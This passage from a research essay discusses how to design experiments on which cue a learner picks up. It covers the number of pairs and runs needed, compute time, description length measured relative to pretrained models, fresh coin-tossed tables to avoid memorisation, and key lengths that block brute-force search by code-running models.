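If K determined the choice, ten pairs would be enough to show it, since the probability of ten wins out of ten by chance is about one in a thousand. Establishing a tie would take more pairs. With one yes-or-no result per pair, 400 pairs would fix the share of wins to within about 5 percentage points. If each run took an hour, they would take about 17 days on one graphics processor. Paren's study comprised more than 50,000 runs, the longest of which took over two days. Even at a minute each, 50,000 runs would take 35 days. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the reason people haven't run this test.

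### Pretrained models

Pretrained models add a difficulty that smaller networks do not, because the length of a description depends on what the model has already learned. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of *Hamlet*. Someone who has never seen the play needs the full text or a compressed file, whereas someone who has memorised it needs only the title. They propose measuring description length relative to everything the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point.

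The counting argument still works when description length is measured relative to a trained model, if the experimenter generates the tables by tossing coins after training has ended. Few tables have a short description, even when the description can use the model's weights without counting their length. A table that was already on the internet is less safe, because the model may have memorised it and could then retrieve it from a short label, so every experiment would need new tables.

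Comparing two natural cues, such as a word and the sentiment of a review, is harder. Pretraining may have shortened the description of the rule based on either cue, and nobody knows how to calculate the shortest description of each rule given the model's billions of weights. The length of a Python program for each rule doesn't account for what the model has learned. A code length obtained by training the model does, but it again measures simplicity with the same learner whose cue choice it is supposed to predict.

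The learner's tools also matter. A 20-bit key has only about a million possible values. Gradient descent would probably still find no pattern in the cipher's output, but a model that can write and run code might guess which cipher the experimenter used, try every key and recover the entire table. To test such a model, the experimenter would need a key long enough to rule out this search.
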